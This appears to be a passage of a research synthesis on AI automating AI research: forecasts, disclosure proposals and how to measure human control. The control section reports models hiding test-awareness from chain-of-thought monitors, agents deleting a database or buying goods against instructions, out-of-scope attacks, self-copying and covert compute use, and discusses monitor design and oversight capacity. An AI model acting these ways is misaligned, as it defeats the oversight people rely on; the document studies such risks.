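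METR's estimate of 1.9 times is close to the threshold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, as METR thinks, it contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That puts Anthropic below the threshold, but the range is wide enough that it could be on either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing about her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

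The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already improving quickly. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's recent pace on its own version of the capabilities index is more than three times the pace Epoch AI measured before April 2024. But that comparison includes the speed-up of 2024, which AI probably did little to cause. An earlier baseline therefore makes it easier to show that progress has doubled, but harder to attribute the doubling to AI.

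### From productivity to progress

Before METR's review, Anthropic had judged that it was far from doubling overall progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported the fourfold productivity gain and estimated that a doubling would take a gain of roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers. Its author doubts the fourfold gain is real and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. He reads a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight times.

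The table shows how much these estimates differ if a given percentage gain in productivity always adds the same percentage to the pace of progress.

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Pace of progress after a fourfold gain | Gain needed to make progress 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | About 17-fold |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | About 5-fold |
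| 5-fold (Redwood author) | 1.8 times | About 3.4-fold |

If METR is right that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, the company's conversion would imply that AI has made its staff 17 times as productive, which nobody claims. That suggests Anthropic's 40-fold estimate was too high and its spring assessment too reassuring. METR could also have given AI too much credit. In that case, a smaller productivity gain could explain the data, and Anthropic's conversion might still be right.

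### What outsiders ask companies to report

Better data on the companies' own research would narrow these ranges. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities to decide which signs of AI R&D automation to track. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the signs into measures of general ability, benchmarks for AI research, and information from inside companies. Benchmarks can give early warning, but the workshop participants knew of none for the two most advanced kinds of work, generating research ideas and setting a research direction. Information from inside companies reflects real use but may arrive late.

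Some of AI companies' internal indicators are more revealing than the share of code that AI writes. Companies could report the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far their internal models are ahead of those they sell. If a company laid off junior research engineers and kept hiring research scientists, this might show that it expected to automate engineering first. It would also be revealing if researchers who handed one task to AI kept finding that progress depended on a new one it couldn't do, because people would then remain a bottleneck even as AI's share of the work kept rising.

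*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by the governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes further measures, including the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of staff, and how researchers divide their time. Chan and his colleagues also want to know whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research, and whether oversight keeps pace.

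Cunningham and colleagues ask for numbers that would fit directly into their model of the feedback loop. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. As a cheap substitute for randomised experiments, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Answers of 10, 20 and 90 per cent would mean that adding only researchers or only computing power does little, so automating the researchers alone would soon run into a shortage of chips. Answers of 45, 45 and 90 per cent would make that bottleneck much less likely.

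GovAI wants governments to require AI companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The companies have published figures similar to some of those GovAI wants.

| What outsiders ask for | Closest published figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Anthropic's automation index | Doesn't show how valuable the work is |
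| Pace of progress | OpenAI's perplexity curve | Covers pretraining only |
| Division of research spending | Anthropic's split of computing power between safety and other research | Doesn't separate experiments from running AI, and leaves out staff |
| AI's role in major decisions | OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities | Gives no detail about how AI influences them |

In one week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, so the split is an imperfect measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues also need a different split to estimate the strength of the loop.

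### Who checks the figures

Toner and colleagues describe the available data as patchy and largely voluntary. Collecting it costs money, publishing it can help competitors, and a company may choose figures that attract investors, such as those showing rapid automation. But a company that reports a sustained doubling has crossed its own safety threshold, so outsiders can't assume that every figure is too high. A company could advertise how much work its AI does and still interpret the resulting speed-up cautiously.

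Legal requirements could make the data more regular. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI revealed little about how far companies had automated their research. Some people at the workshop warned that strict rules could backfire, because companies that now share some information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release. As a compromise, companies could give governments detailed data in private and publish a shorter version.

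Readers can't fully check even METR's review of Anthropic. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR acknowledged that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust the judgement of METR's researchers, who could see the evidence, on the question that most affects whether the speed-up will continue.

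Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the automation index. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other companies could reproduce the index if third parties validated the results.

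Even honest evaluators could disagree about what the data mean. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect an explosion and experts who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, and a rising share of automated work is consistent with both. More basic errors would be easier to find. For example, if Anthropic changes the model that rates its work records and the new one gives the same work higher ratings, the index will rise even if nothing else has changed. Outside researchers could test for this by rating a sample of the same records without knowing which month each one came from.

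## What experts expect, from interviews and forecasts

AI researchers and professional forecasters mostly accept that AI could speed up its own development. They disagree about how likely this is, how soon it could happen and how much it would change outside AI labs. Forecasts that seem decades apart often concern different events, but some disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question.

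### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four previously had, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and other technology firms.

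The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself and no longer needs human intervention. This definition combines faster growth with independence from humans, so a researcher who expected only one of them had no clear answer to give. The interviewers deliberately used a broad definition of AI that automates AI research, counting any system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so the coding assistants of 2025 arguably qualified already.

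| Subject | Count |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| AI will first master coding, then gradually work more autonomously | 17 of 25 |
| Technical limits give reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
| Having research ideas and carrying them out are separate abilities | 15 of 25 |
| AI cannot recursively improve itself | 2 of 25 |
| Companies will keep models that can do AI research to themselves | 10 of the 20 with a clear view |

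At least 11 people must have both doubted explosive growth and ranked automated AI research among the worst risks. These views are compatible because the two most common worries could come true even if progress became only a few times faster. Eighteen people thought automated AI research would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control it.

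Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher criticized the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected gradual change.

Each side had explanations for the other's view. A former company researcher said that people in the laboratories had watched one objection after another prove false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants also thought that believers tend to leave universities for companies, and that companies exaggerate to please investors. Company staff may therefore have better evidence and stronger reasons to overstate that evidence.

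The counts can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found seven participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops and ten through personal contacts. People who think the subject is a waste of time were probably less likely to be asked, or to accept. Only one author categorised the themes. The abstract also gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for companies keeping models to themselves, and the detailed results don't explain the difference.

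### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but someone who calls an outcome "possible" could mean a chance of 2 per cent or 60 per cent. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) collected probabilities from eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

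Effective compute is a single number that combines gains from better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose a new model uses twice as much training compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance. A developer with the old algorithms would have needed four times the old model's compute to match the new model, so effective compute has grown fourfold. Under METR's definition, this developer would have about three months to adapt the old algorithms to the larger compute budget.

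According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra used the measure in 2020 to estimate when developers could afford enough training to match the human brain. Her median estimate was 2050. The measure is hard to apply across large differences in ability, because a test that challenges the new model may be too hard for the old one. METR's question therefore relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge the models' economic value.

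Tripling the pace is a demanding condition. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, effective compute would grow about 1.8 billion-fold in six years. Achieving that in two years would require growth of about 43,000-fold a year, compared with the 1,000-fold in Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so an explosion that started in late 2028 would have to be enormous to make up for the slower months before it.

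METR then asked what the forecasters would think if AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a tripling rose from 8 to 18 per cent, while the specialists' hardly moved, at 20.5 per cent. METR takes this as a sign that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement. Both groups would still think a tripling unlikely, though. The specialists put the probability above 50 per cent only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and even then some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

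The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen outside the laboratories. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use in a single year. The specialists' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a tenfold acceleration of AI progress. The specialists generally thought that even a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

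METR calls these results only suggestive, because the groups were small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The results also date from August 2025, and since then Anthropic's pace on its own capability index has risen to more than three times the industry's pace before April 2024. If the two scales are comparable and that pace lasts two years, an event that the specialists thought unlikely might already be under way.

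### Fast and slow forecasts

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic also thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated by the end of 2028.

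A panel of AI experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that had also worked on METR's survey, forecasts much later dates. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters put that date at 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

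| Forecast | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | AI research with no human involvement | None stated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best people working without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| METR's specialists, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | None | 20% before 2029 |
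| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

The panel's definition of AGI is by far the hardest to meet. The system must be on sale, do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and cost no more than five times as much as that person. An AI could replace Anthropic's research staff and still not meet the definition because it was mediocre at tax law, or excellent at it but ten times as expensive as a human lawyer.

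The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. This is easy to misread because they could agree some time after AGI arrives. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented this type of answer.

The panel and the AI Futures Project also expected different rates of progress towards the same milestone, so different definitions can't explain the whole gap. The panel predicted when an AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. While the survey was still open, METR published an estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that task length doubled every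 four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that spring, it would reach eight hours in less than six months.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, partly because the group had come to expect less speedup of research from AI before then. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

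New data explain only part of that change. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thinks is enough for full coding automation from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

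They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the gain in engineers' speed from using AI. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but this method depends on productivity estimates that researchers have had great difficulty checking.

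The November forecast followed METR's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them, but as recently as August he had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

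Other people changed their forecasts after the same report. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, but "not so far under". According to the post, Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. thezvi complains that much of what METR found was already clear from the companies' own statements.

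These updates don't independently confirm one another, because they all respond to METR's uncertain estimate for one company. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates months before METR's report, so those dates don't show how its members would have reacted to it.

### How the same data can support both sides

New evidence may not lead the two sides to agree. At CSET's workshop on automated AI research, Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. The table lists four of these pictures and how each could explain the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads.

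| Picture | Expected course | Possible reading of Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI removes each bottleneck soon after it appears, and the gains compound | An early stage of runaway progress |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but its results are too small to drive further gains | More automation, with a plateau ahead |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of the whole | The easy tasks are being used up |
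| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | People are moving on to other tasks |

Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame clumsy software and predict a sudden improvement once developers fix it. Both explanations are reasonable, and each lets people keep their forecast despite the evidence. Similarly, if nobody has run into a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or AI research may not have reached it.

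The two sides would learn more from new results if they committed in advance to what those results would mean. METR's survey asked forecasters to do this for month-long research projects, and the superforecasters' answers moved. But that result was hypothetical, and a real one would leave more room for argument. In the shadow evaluations, for example, agents handled the engineering but wrote papers that reviewers rejected. A sceptic could point to the agents' poor judgement, while an optimist could point to how much they had done and wait for the next model.

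Workshop participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research would soon be good at other work. It could quickly learn law or engineering if it needs little data to learn a new job, but it would take longer if it needs large amounts of data from each occupation or months of trial and error. If that delay is long enough, the forecasts of 2027 and 2050 could both be right, but if abilities transfer easily, at least one is badly wrong.

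### How accurate the forecasters have been

Most forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commenting on the post cautioned that the test was small, since the model had solved only five problems.

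The forecasting errors in mathematics were larger. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the result.

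Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is some evidence against dismissing their forecasts as advertising. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

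Forecasters' accuracy on other subjects is not enough alone to determine whose AI forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable.

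Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in the past, which is a reason to expect higher scores than they now predict. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration, because forecasters can underestimate a steady trend and still be right about whether progress feeds back on itself. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single median date shows neither the disagreement nor the uncertainty, and it could shift if the panel's membership changed, even if no expert had changed their mind.

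## What human control means and how it is measured

Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would advance faster than humans could control it. Researchers need to define and measure control to tell whether this is happening, since forecasts of speed can't settle the question, but they have not agreed on how to do either.

### Control in engineering and in society

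Control engineers have an exact definition. They call a system controllable if the available inputs can bring it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. For the simplest class of systems, they write:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the system's state, and u is the list of inputs an operator can choose. A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes how the inputs affect it. If x contains n numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. The inputs can then push the state in every direction, directly or through the system's own dynamics.

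If one pump fills or drains two tanks at the same rate, its operator can raise or lower both levels but can never change the difference between them. The matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, and a stronger pump wouldn't change that. Similarly, a government whose only tool slowed all AI research equally could change the pace of progress but not the balance between making AI more capable and making it safe.

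Passing the test doesn't guarantee useful control, because the test puts no limit on the strength of the inputs. A car with weak brakes passes, but it may not stop before it hits a wall. The operator also has to be able to tell what state the system is in, a separate property that engineers call observability.

Nobody can write down A and B for an AI company, let alone a society, and the equation doesn't specify who chooses the target. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) therefore develops the broader idea of "setting and getting" goals. In its account, people or organisations are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People don't control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw.

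On this account, control requires that people can choose goals and change them when they fail. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. The goals of an organisation's parts must also fit those of the whole. For example, a delivery company whose drivers care only about finishing early may lose control of its deliveries even though every truck works.

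AI can therefore reduce people's control without gaining any itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that judges could not establish the facts even if they switched off every computer in the building. But this broad definition covers both a botched product launch and an AI takeover, so they always ask who has lost control, and at what level. A company whose coding agents ignore instructions for an afternoon has lost control of a task but not of its business.

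### Severity, permanence and intent

Policy documents mostly define loss of control more narrowly. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". METR's sample policy for companies, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), uses the same words.

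The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, reserves the term for much worse cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether a very difficult recovery would count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording.

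*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents that the European definition covers if read literally, because the users couldn't reliably direct the system. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database after the user had told it not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues call such easily contained events "deviations" and argue that the code's drafters can't have meant to include them, since the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole EU market.

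They use "bounded" loss of control for events that cause great damage and are hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. A deviation becomes a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage, the inflation-adjusted threshold at which the US government counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

To find out what other authors mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works. They found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of these were bounded losses, and the other four ended in extinction. The review is good evidence that writers reserve the term for disasters, but weaker evidence about what such disasters would be like. Because Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate to rate both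 the severity and the persistence of each scenario, their data can't show whether severe losses of control also tend to last.

The severity of a loss of control does not determine whether it is permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people might permanently lose control without dying out, for example if AI systems pushed them to the margins of society. A loss of control could also do enormous damage for a week and then end when engineers cut the power.

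Authors also differ on whether an AI has to work against people for control to be lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on "active" loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight. To do this, they need the right abilities, a tendency to use them that way, and enough access to cause harm. The tendency could come from faulty training or from a person who deliberately directs the system. The report treats "passive" loss, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, as a separate problem. The Singapore Consensus includes both.

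| Definition | Smallest loss it covers | Must the loss last? | Must an AI undermine control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Any goal that people can no longer reliably achieve | No | No |
| EU code | Any failure if read literally, but probably only large ones | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | About $1.4 billion in damage | It must be hard to contain | No, a malfunction is enough |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Particularly severe" scenarios | Regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | Yes, in the cases it concentrates on |
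| Singapore Consensus | No minimum stated | There must be no clear way back | No |

An agent that escapes a test environment for a day could thus count as a loss of control under the EU's definition but only as a malfunction under the international report's. In February 2026, before that year's most serious incidents, the report concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control as it defines the term. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, still found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it recommended continued monitoring.

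### Visibility and authorised scope

Operators need to know how much control they have before they lose it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a warning system that intelligence agencies use. The adapted version has seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At level 1, researchers have seen such behaviour only in experiments. At level 2 it appears in isolated real incidents, and at level 3 in consistent patterns. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

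Below level 5, the scale mostly reflects how often and how badly AI systems misbehave. This doesn't show how easily operators can stop or correct them, since even a system that rarely misbehaves could be impossible to correct when it does. A fuller measure of control would also include what operators can see, how often systems exceed their authority, how quickly people can stop them, and how much people can undo.

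Operators can see part of what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, warns that this text can be incomplete. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had recognised it was being tested in 29 per cent of transcripts, but the text mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. A monitor that read only the text would have missed nearly all of these cases. Monitoring could also become harder because researchers are developing models that do more of their reasoning in numbers instead of words. OpenAI has said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

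A company can test its monitors by planting known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many they flag. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted cases is probably useful, but the company chose those cases and can't plant a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

How often a system exceeds its authorised scope is easier to express as a number. According to The Next Web, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in about 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The institute counted completed attacks, so the older model might have tried just as often but failed more.

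Low violation rates are hard to confirm by testing. If a model stays within its scope in all of 1,000 test runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. A company that gave it 100,000 similar tasks a day might then see up to 300 violations daily.

### Stopping a system and undoing its work

The time needed to stop a system runs from the first harmful action to the end of the last one. In that time, operators have to notice the problem, agree on what to do and carry out the shutdown. Cutting the power may take seconds, but that doesn't help much if a company spends two days deciding whether an alarm is real. The incidents of 2026 provide some actual response times.

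The EU code sets time limits for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but not for stopping them. Companies have two days to report an incident if a model contributed to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that define it. Companies have 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period begins only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring could report an incident months after the harm began and still meet the deadline.

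Human control can fail when an order to stop never comes, comes too late or ends too early. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety engineering method to look for such failures in how people supervise a system, even when no part of the system has broken. The paper covers both sudden loss of control, such as when a model copies itself out of a laboratory, and gradual loss.

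Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include the ability to reverse unwanted outcomes in their definition of control. Engineers can restore a deleted database from a backup, but they can't take back a stolen password or erase a copy of a model on a server they don't know about. In early 2026, models still couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

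Reversing a research decision can be harder than restoring a file. If an AI creates training data for its successor, and that successor creates data for the next model, a flaw in the first model may spread to all of them. The company would have to go back to the last model it trusts and give up everything it has built since. The faster the company is progressing, the more it loses by going back, and the stronger its managers' reason to hope that the flaw is harmless. If its pace has doubled, for example, going back three months erases progress that would have taken six months at the old pace.

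### Human approval of research decisions

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A manager who approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each and probably understands very few of them.

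After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-relevant details of how they train and test their models, even when agents do most of the work. Developers should also be able to detect agents that use computing power without authorisation, for example to secretly train another model. Both should be in place by the time a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. At that point, it would also be very expensive for managers to refuse the agents' proposals and have people do the work.

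Clymer and colleagues set a second threshold, based on speed, at the point where AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model. By then, companies should be able to keep their models from being stolen or copying themselves, and should be telling governments quickly about new dangers. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so companies need to start before they reach either threshold.

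Clymer and colleagues suggest that companies track how close they are to the first threshold by measuring how much code agents write and how long the agents' tasks are. These figures measure how much work people have delegated but not how carefully they check it. A company could also record how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how long they spend on it. But a low rejection rate could mean either careless review or good proposals. Planting flawed proposals would be a better test. If reviewers approved 90 out of 100 flawed proposals, their approval would be close to a formality.

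### When output outgrows review

Lermen argues that automated research will soon produce more than people can oversee. He assumes 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or nearly a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would cover about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, that share will fall to about a millionth in four years.

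People don't need to read all of this, just as a manager doesn't read every message employees write. Most of an agent's output is intermediate steps. A better measure of the burden is the number of consequential decisions, such as starting an expensive experiment, changing a safety test or giving another agent access to a server.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 30,000 agents that each make one consequential decision an hour, and a human reviewer can check ten decisions an hour. Checking every decision would take 3,000 reviewers working at once, or about 12,600 employees on 40-hour weeks if the agents run around the clock. The table compares this with cheaper arrangements. It assumes that one decision in 10,000 is harmful, or about 504 a week, and that reviewers recognise every harmful decision they see.

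| Arrangement | Reviewers on duty | Harmful decisions missed per week |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 3,000 | 0 |
| People check a random 8 per cent | 240 | About 464 |
| An AI flags 1 per cent for people to check, including 95 per cent of the harmful decisions | 30 | About 25 |

Random checks prevent very little harm, but they reveal a recurring problem fairly quickly. The 240 reviewers would find a harmful decision about every four hours, and in that time the agents would have made about a dozen such decisions. Random checks may be enough if people can undo the damage, but not if one of those decisions released a copy of the model.

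The best reply to Lermen is that AI can help with the review. In the example, it sharply reduces both the staff needed and the number of harmful decisions missed. But only about one in 100 of the flagged decisions is harmful, so each reviewer would find one roughly every ten hours. Lermen notes that people who supervise reliable machines tend to stop checking carefully. If bored reviewers approved a fifth of the harmful decisions the AI had flagged, the number missed each week would rise from 25 to about 121.

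A second AI reviewer could help if it made different mistakes. If it caught 95 per cent of the 25 harmful decisions that the first one missed each week, about one would get past both. If it missed the same ones, all 25 would. Using the same model to do the work and to check it is therefore risky. Clymer and colleagues advise companies not to let AI systems judge evidence about safety without compelling reasons to trust them. Lermen adds that alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy AI reviewer.

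An AI reviewer can make the volume of output manageable without being fully trustworthy, though. A company can use an older model that it understands better, test it with planted errors, and have people check every decision that can't be undone. If those decisions made up 1 per cent of the total, 30 reviewers on duty could check them all. But they would be hard to identify in advance, because the company may discover only months later that a small change to training code can't be undone.

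### Is control impossible in principle?

Some researchers think no amount of review would be enough to control a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose a perfect safety checker could tell whether any program would harm people. To find out whether a given harmless program stops, someone could write a new program that runs the harmless one and, if it finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original one stops, so checking it for harm would solve Turing's problem. Since that problem can't be solved, no such checker can exist.

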